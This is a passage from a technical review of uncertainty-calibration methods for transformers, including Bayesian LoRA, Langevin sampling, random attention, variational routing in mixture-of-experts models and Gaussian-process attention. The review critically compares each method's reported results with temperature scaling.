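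Laplace was slower than MLE at prediction and needed far more memory than any other method, with a gap that grew with model size. Yang and colleagues had reported that their method used only 1 to 5% more memory, but they measured memory use while fine-tuning and collecting the curvature. Samplawski and colleagues measured it during prediction, which also requires the derivatives of the logits for each input.

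For someone who only wants a well-calibrated classifier, Samplawski and colleagues recommend collecting a validation set and fitting a temperature.

### Two newer methods

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, allow the adapter weights to vary together. They generate each of A and B from a small random matrix U, whose distribution can be more flexible than a Gaussian. Given U, the factor has the mean

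T_r U T_c

where T_r and T_c are learned matrices that expand U to full size. This adds about 0.42 million parameters and makes training about 1.2 times as long. They report reductions of up to 84% in ECE and 76% in NLL compared with standard LoRA, on models with 7 to 30 billion weights.

These figures don't show an advantage over temperature scaling. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, which also used Llama 2 on common-sense questions, temperature scaling reduced ECE by 82% on ARC-Challenge and NLL by 76% on the medium Winogrande set. Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which takes a tenth of the target probability from the correct answer and spreads it evenly over all answers. A network that fits such targets perfectly never becomes almost certain of an answer. If the standard LoRA runs didn't use smoothing, some of the reduction that Lin and colleagues reported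 didn't come from the distribution over weights.

Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, provide a harder test of the explanation, since they include temperature scaling and use the benchmark's own code for the baselines. Their method follows Langevin dynamics, which samples from a posterior by adding random noise to each gradient step:

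w ← w − η∇L(w) + √(2η) ε

L is the negative log posterior up to a constant, η is the step size and ε is standard normal noise. The method doesn't assume that the weights are independent or that the posterior is Gaussian. Small batches of data give noisy gradients, and Sahin and colleagues found evidence that the errors in these gradients are occasionally very large during LoRA fine-tuning. Their sampler, RA-LMC, therefore takes the geometric median of three batch gradients, which one extreme gradient can't move far. It then subtracts this median from a fourth gradient, limits the length of the difference and adds it to the median. For language models, they pass the result to AdamW and add Gaussian noise after each update. Their convergence proofs cover a different step-size rule.

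| Method | Accuracy, OpenBookQA | NLL | ECE | Accuracy, SLAKE | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 91.4% | 0.617 | 0.070 | 89.2% | 1.070 | 0.103 |
| MLE, temperature-scaled | 91.4% | 0.293 | 0.031 | 89.2% | 0.278 | 0.036 |
| BLoB | 90.8% | 0.299 | 0.028 | 88.9% | 0.242 | 0.021 |
| ScalaBL | 90.9% | 0.285 | 0.035 | 89.2% | 0.254 | 0.035 |
| Langevin, plain gradients | 86.7% | 0.370 | 0.045 | 89.9% | 0.289 | 0.059 |
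| RA-LMC | 92.1% | 0.264 | 0.030 | 90.6% | 0.254 | 0.051 |

These results are for models with 4 billion weights. The baseline scores are close to those reported by Samplawski and colleagues, which makes both sets of scores more credible. RA-LMC had the highest accuracy on both datasets and the lowest NLL on OpenBookQA, where a strong model and 5,000 examples should have left little room for improvement. Its calibration matched that of temperature scaling on OpenBookQA but was worse on SLAKE.

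The sampler answers about three more of 500 test questions correctly than MLE on OpenBookQA, and five more of 355 on SLAKE. Its lower NLL on OpenBookQA is harder to dismiss, but may not come from sampling the posterior. Each update combines four batch gradients, so the sampler processes four times as much data as ordinary training with the same batch size and number of updates. The comparison doesn't include an AdamW run with these more reliable gradients and no added noise. Applying temperature scaling to such a run would show whether sampling contributed anything beyond better adapter weights.

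## Moving the randomness from weights to attention and activations

Cinquin and colleagues suspected that the failures of 2021 arose because it is too hard, in a transformer, to turn a distribution over weights into a meaningful distribution over functions. Even simple noise on the weights passes through matrix products, softmaxes and normalisation layers, so its effect on the predictions is hard to foresee. A prior placed directly on the predictions, such as DirClip, avoids this problem. Cinquin and colleagues instead introduced randomness between the weights and the predictions, by keeping the model's weights fixed after training and making the attention weights random.

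Within a single linear layer, noise on the weights is equivalent to noise on the outputs, so distance from the output can't be all that matters. If a matrix with independent noise of variance σ² on every weight multiplies a vector u, each output has noise of variance σ²‖u‖². Adding that much noise directly to the output gives the same distribution for that vector.

Weight noise and activation noise differ when a model processes many vectors. One sampled weight matrix applies to every token, whereas activation noise is usually drawn separately for each token. Activation noise can also depend on the input in any way a network can learn, so it is more flexible than weight noise. For example, if a normalisation layer comes first, the squared norm of the input vector, ‖u‖², is nearly the same for all tokens, so equal noise on every weight adds about the same variance to each token's output.

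The ELBO includes the KL penalty for random weights once for the whole training set, but includes the penalty for random activations once per example. Random activations therefore avoid the collapse that can occur in a model with more weights than training examples. But more data doesn't narrow their distribution, so this noise is not epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense.

### Random attention in the 2021 networks

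Gaussian attention adds Gaussian noise to the attention scores before the softmax and learns its variance by variational inference. Dirichlet attention randomises the attention weights themselves. A Dirichlet distribution produces positive numbers that sum to one, as a row of attention weights does. If A_i is the ordinary softmax row for token i, the random row follows a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

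α = a A_i

where the sharpness a is a single learned number. The average of the random row is A_i, and the entry for token j has variance A_ij(1 − A_ij)/(a + 1). An attention weight of 0.7 has a standard deviation of 0.14 when a is 9 and 0.05 when a is 99. As a grows, the layer turns back into ordinary attention.

To draw a row, the method samples a gamma-distributed number with shape α_k for each token k and divides by the total. A gamma sample has no simple formula like w = μ + σε through which to differentiate, so Cinquin and colleagues use implicit reparameterisation. Let F(z | α) be the probability of a value below z, and q(z) the density. If α changes slightly, z must move so that F stays the same, which gives

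dz/dα = −(∂F/∂α) / q(z)

The prior is proportional to the same softmax row, so the KL penalty does not pull the attention towards a uniform average. The training data therefore also influence the prior through the learned weights, which Cinquin and colleagues had objected to in the work of Xue and colleagues.

They also tried versions in which the noise variance or the sharpness depends on the input.

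| Task and metric | MLE | Gaussian | Gaussian, input-dependent | Dirichlet | Dirichlet, input-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series 1, log-likelihood | −26.21 | −26.16 | −26.18 | −22.04 | −25.24 |
| Series 1, error in predicted variance | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.045 | 0.430 | 0.101 |
| Series 2, log-likelihood | −26.57 | −26.37 | −25.33 | −24.84 | −26.26 |
| Series 2, error in predicted variance | 16.9 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 17.9 | 20.2 |
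| Tagging, log-likelihood | −3.71 | −3.97 | −4.09 | −3.97 | −3.86 |
| Tagging, ECE | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| MNIST, log-likelihood | −0.074 | −0.072 | −0.084 | −0.105 | −0.096 |
| MNIST, ECE | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.028 |

Dirichlet attention's score of −22.04 on the first series is the most impressive result, but it is too high to be correct. The noise in that series has variance 0.5, so a model that matched the process exactly would average −½ ln(2π × 0.5) − ½, or −1.07, per step. Over 24 steps this comes to −25.7, and chance variation over 80 test sequences should move it by only about 0.4. MLE and concrete dropout scored close to this limit. Dirichlet attention scored far above it, even though its typical error in the predicted variance (√0.430, or 0.66) was larger than the true variance. Its squared error was no better than MLE's, so the values it was predicting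 don't seem to have leaked into its input. The score may have been computed incorrectly.

The second series gives more credible support. A perfect model would score much higher there than any of these methods, and input-dependent Gaussian attention improved on MLE in both log-likelihood and squared error (1.089 versus 1.170). On tagging, every version had a slightly lower ECE than MLE but a worse log-likelihood. On MNIST, only plain Gaussian attention did as well as MLE.

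The closest test of the hypothesis compares Gaussian attention with Gaussian noise on the weights of the first attention layer. The two performed equally well on the first series. Gaussian attention had a better log-likelihood on the second series (−26.37 versus −30.50), on tagging (−3.97 versus −4.38) and on MNIST (−0.072 versus −0.135), and was better calibrated on both classification tasks.

This fits the hypothesis, but other differences could explain it. The weight-space version used a prior that pulls the weights towards zero, while Gaussian attention does not constrain the underlying weights in this way. On tagging, the weight-space version had 95.9% accuracy, almost the same as linearised Laplace, which started from a network trained with a Gaussian prior. The prior may therefore have reduced accuracy more than the noise did. The number of random quantities also differed. A single-head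 attention layer of width 32 has about 4,000 weights, whereas Dirichlet attention learns one sharpness parameter.

A model with harmless noise would also match MLE. Even very noisy attention only changes how a layer averages existing value vectors, and the residual connection still preserves each token's own vector. If training made the attention noise small, the model would behave almost like the MLE network. So these results show that noise can be added to a transformer without ruining it, but they don't show that the noise improves its uncertainty estimates.

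### Random routing in mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models replace the feed-forward layers with mixtures of experts. Each such layer contains dozens of small networks, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's vector u by a matrix W_r to get one score per expert, applies a softmax and keeps the K highest. Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, argue that weight noise reaches these decisions only indirectly, which makes it hard to choose a sensible prior. They put the distribution on the scores instead:

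l = uW_r + Δμ(u) + L(u)ε

A small added network reads u and predicts both a shift Δμ and a triangular matrix L, so the scores have covariance LLᵀ and related experts can vary together. The prior is a Gaussian of unit variance centred on the original scores. With N experts the penalty per token is

½ ( tr(LLᵀ) + ‖Δμ‖² − N − ln det(LLᵀ) )

Full covariance is affordable here because the models have at most 64 experts to choose from in a layer.

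Li and Wicker fine-tuned each model for three epochs with LoRA, then froze it and trained the added networks on ten layers for up to ten more epochs. The table shows OpenBookQA results for Granite (3 billion weights), Qwen (14 billion) and DeepSeek (16 billion).

| Randomness | Accuracy, Granite | NLL, Granite | ECE, Granite | NLL, Qwen | ECE, Qwen | NLL, DeepSeek | ECE, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
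| None | 74.6% | 1.380 | 0.252 | 1.370 | 0.127 | 1.120 | 0.168 |
| Dropout in the router | 73.4% | 0.650 | 0.037 | 0.982 | 0.064 | 0.729 | 0.103 |
| SWAG on router weights | 73.6% | 0.652 | 0.041 | 0.912 | 0.098 | 0.665 | 0.140 |
| Scores, independent | 74.2% | 0.654 | 0.026 | 0.724 | 0.028 | 0.476 | 0.067 |
| Scores, correlated | 74.0% | 0.652 | 0.015 | 0.694 | 0.014 | 0.447 | 0.054 |

The paper's headline result is that score noise reduced Granite's ECE from 0.252 to 0.015, but noise on the router's weights achieved over 85% of that reduction and the same NLL. The remaining difference is hard to interpret because there were only 500 test questions. With that many questions, a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly from 50% to 100% would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance. Score noise had a clearer advantage on Qwen and DeepSeek, where its NLL was also well below that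 of weight noise.

Granite was also extremely overconfident to begin with. At 74.6% accuracy, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.254 to the ECE, so the deterministic model must have been nearly certain of almost every answer. Almost any method that made its predictions less confident would have improved its calibration. Li and Wicker's "temperature scaling" baseline doesn't test this, because it applies the temperature to the random choice of experts and not to the final answer. It lowered Granite's accuracy to 71.6%, whereas ordinary temperature scaling doesn't change accuracy.

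Some of the other baseline figures look doubtful. On SciQ, a set of science questions, deterministic Granite had 85.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.223. With 15% of answers wrong, overconfidence can account for at most 0.150 of that ECE. The remaining 0.073 or more would have to come from underconfidence, yet Li and Wicker describe the baseline as overconfident. They also report a maximum calibration error of 1.462 for one model, although this measure cannot exceed 1.

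At test time, the router draws 35 sets of scores, averages their softmax outputs and picks the top K experts, which the model runs once. A Bayesian average over networks would instead average the networks' predictions. With many samples, the router's average approaches a fixed value for each token, so the model becomes an ordinary deterministic network with a modified router. Some of the gain may come from the shift Δμ and the extra epochs. Training the same added network without noise would show how much.

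The choice of layers mattered more than the kind of randomness. Li and Wicker selected the ten layers where small disturbances changed the choice of experts most. When they instead added correlated score noise to the first ten layers, Granite's ECE was 0.242, compared with 0.193 for ten middle layers and 0.104 for the last ten. Dropout in the router showed the same order, with an ECE of 0.302 for the first ten layers, 0.128 for the last ten and 0.037 for the selected ten. Later layers did better than earlier ones, as the hypothesis would suggest, but the best set was spread through the whole network.

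Router noise also helped to recognise unfamiliar subjects. Granite's average AUROC was 0.652 using the ordinary router's entropy, 0.717 using the variance of the router's scores under dropout, and 0.749 using the learned variance. Another design learns a temperature for each token's routing, but that temperature alone was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.509. So a network's learned measure of uncertainty doesn't necessarily rise on unfamiliar inputs.

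### Random feed-forward units

*Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (Ruffenach, 2026) puts the noise inside the feed-forward layers. Each unit computes the mean and width of a Gaussian from its input, samples a hidden state from that Gaussian, and decodes the state into an activation. The prior for the state depends on the unit's recent states. Besides the KL penalty, training includes a term that keeps the average squared mean within a chosen range, so that the hidden state stays in use and doesn't grow without limit. The model averages its predictions over several random passes.

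Ruffenach trained small variational and deterministic models on about 20,000 examples of stories and their prompts, with fixed word embeddings. The variational model had a lower perplexity (105.3 against 119.0) but a worse ECE (0.051 against 0.035). In a smaller run with 2,000 examples, the variational model was better on both, with a perplexity of 198 against 255 and an ECE of 0.044 against 0.060.

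The perplexity gain looks like a regularisation effect. The deterministic model performed best after three of five epochs and then overfitted, while the variational one kept improving to the end. A deterministic model with well-tuned dropout might have done the same. A variational unit also needs extra trainable maps for its mean, width and decoder, so the two models may differ in capacity.

Disagreement between samples accounted for only 2.8% of the variational model's predictive uncertainty, which is plausible for next-word prediction. The disagreement was 0.136 nats, so if the percentage is a share of total entropy, that entropy was about 4.85 nats. The model's NLL was 4.67. A calibrated model's entropy equals its NLL on average, so this model was probably underconfident, which may be why calibration got worse. A temperature slightly below 1 might have corrected the underconfidence.

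The KL penalty was almost zero in the second and third layers, which means their distributions had collapsed onto their priors. The experiment therefore mainly tested random units in the first layer and provides little evidence about whether noise works better closer to the output.

### Changing attention at inference

Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, avoid training altogether. They run a fine-tuned BERT several times with dropout on, and measure how much each token's embedding varies between passes. U(x_i) is the standard deviation of token i's embedding, averaged over its coordinates. The method then shrinks the attention scores s_ij of an uncertain token:

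s_ij → s_ij e^(−λU(x_i))

All the scores in row i shrink by the same factor, so this acts as a temperature of e^(λU) that spreads that token's attention more evenly. Hossain and colleagues also tried using the uncertainty of the token receiving attention, U(x_j), to reduce the influence of unstable tokens. That works only for positive scores, because shrinking a negative score moves it up towards zero and gives the unstable token more attention.

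U is unlikely to measure what the model doesn't know. Dropout at rate p sets a coordinate z to zero with probability p and otherwise to z/(1 − p). The result has a standard deviation of |z|√(p/(1 − p)), which is |z|/3 at the embedding dropout rate of 0.1. Given enough passes, U is therefore a third of the average absolute value of the embedding's coordinates, whether or not the word is familiar. BERT normalises its embeddings just before this dropout, so U should vary little between tokens. If the coordinates were roughly standard normal, U would be about 0.27 and, with λ = 0.5, every token's attention would have a temperature of about 1.14.

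| ECE | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.107 |
| BERT, temperature-scaled | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.089 |
| UAT-LITE, 10 passes | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.096 |
| UAT-LITE, temperature-scaled | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

The tasks are to judge whether a passage answers a question, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a review is positive. UAT-LITE lowered the average ECE by 10%, half of the roughly 20% reported in the abstract. Ordinary dropout did better on all three tasks with the same number of passes. Another dropout baseline, which used the same dropout rates as UAT-LITE, had a worse average ECE (0.116). Temperature scaling did far better than all of these methods and took less than a millisecond, while UAT-LITE took 22.7 times as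 long as a single pass.

Hossain and colleagues present UAT-LITE as complementary to temperature scaling because it changes how the model gathers evidence. If so, it should rank answers by confidence more accurately. They measured this by averaging the error rate as the model answers more questions, starting with those it is most confident about. On MNLI, this average was slightly worse with UAT-LITE (0.148) than with plain BERT (0.145). On SQuAD 2.0 it was almost unchanged, at 0.318 against 0.319.

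### Gaussian-process attention

A separate line of work treats the output of attention as the prediction of a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which similar inputs have similar outputs. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*, describe and test two versions. Sparse Gaussian process attention (SGPA) replaces the softmax weights with a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two tokens. For each output dimension, the layer then has mean K_qk v and covariance

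K_qq + K_qk ( K_kk⁻¹ S K_kk⁻¹ − K_kk⁻¹ ) K_kq

where v holds the values, S is a learned covariance, and each K contains the similarities between queries (q) and keys (k). A query unlike every key has K_qk near zero and keeps the full prior variance K_qq. In this form, however, the keys are tokens of the same input. A token can thus be uncertain because it differs from its neighbours, which is not the same as differing from the training data.

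The kernel must be symmetric, so SGPA uses the same matrix for queries and keys, which restricts what attention can express. The second version, KEP-SVGP, removes this restriction by combining two Gaussian processes, one for each side of the asymmetric similarity matrix. Dao and colleagues trained small transformers, with seven blocks for CIFAR-10 and five for IMDB.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ECE | NLL | Accuracy, IMDB | ECE | NLL |
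|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 83.8% | 0.125 | 1.09 | 85.6% | 0.070 | 0.395 |
| Temperature-scaled | 83.8% | 0.092 | 0.66 | 85.6% | 0.029 | 0.341 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.1% | 0.095 | 0.84 | 86.0% | 0.042 | 0.347 |
| SGPA | 75.6% | 0.019 | 0.71 | 85.4% | 0.060 | 0.396 |
| KEP-SVGP, last block | 84.5% | 0.109 | 0.82 | 85.8% | 0.055 | 0.379 |
| KEP-SVGP, every block | 82.7% | 0.070 | 0.59 | 84.6% | 0.078 | 0.517 |

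SGPA had by far the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10 but lost eight points of accuracy, and its NLL was worse than temperature scaling's. On IMDB, temperature scaling had lower ECE and NLL than all three Gaussian-process networks. Using KEP-SVGP only in the last block improved accuracy on both datasets but improved calibration only on IMDB.

The temperature-scaled baseline on CIFAR-10 may be weak. Its ECE was 0.092, whereas Wieczorek and colleagues got 0.011 by applying temperature scaling to another small vision transformer on the same dataset. A single temperature fitted on 5,000 validation images should normally remove more of the calibration error.

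Dao and colleagues also propose training one small network to imitate all the blocks of a frozen transformer. At each step, the network predicts a mean and a variance for the next set of features and uses them to sample those features. With an ordinary vision transformer as the frozen model, it reached 85.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its ECE was 0.057, compared with 0.092 for the transformer, both after temperature scaling. However, the small network also differs from the transformer in architecture and training. When they trained it to copy the transformer by ordinary distillation, it reached 84.8% accuracy, so about half of the accuracy gain did not depend on their method.

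### Separating the place of the noise from everything else

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of where the randomness is placed. To do that, a study would need to keep the network, data, tuning effort and number of random quantities the same, and include a temperature-scaled network as a baseline. Cinquin and colleagues kept the network and data the same, but the priors and the number of random quantities differed, and they did not temperature-scale the baseline. Li and Wicker compared noise on a router's weights with noise on its scores, but the method that put noise on the scores also added a trained network. Hossain and colleagues included temperature scaling, but all of UAT-LITE's randomness comes from ordinary dropout.

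A router would allow a cleaner test because it is a single linear layer. One could add Gaussian noise to its weights, compute the resulting variance in each token's scores, and compare the predictions with those obtained by adding noise of the same variance directly to the scores, drawn separately for each token. Both versions would use the same frozen network and need no extra parameters, so any difference in the predictions would have to come from sharing the noise between tokens. Training a network to set the variance for each token would then test whether input-dependent noise is worth learning, provided that a control network of the same size learns to shift the scores without adding noise.
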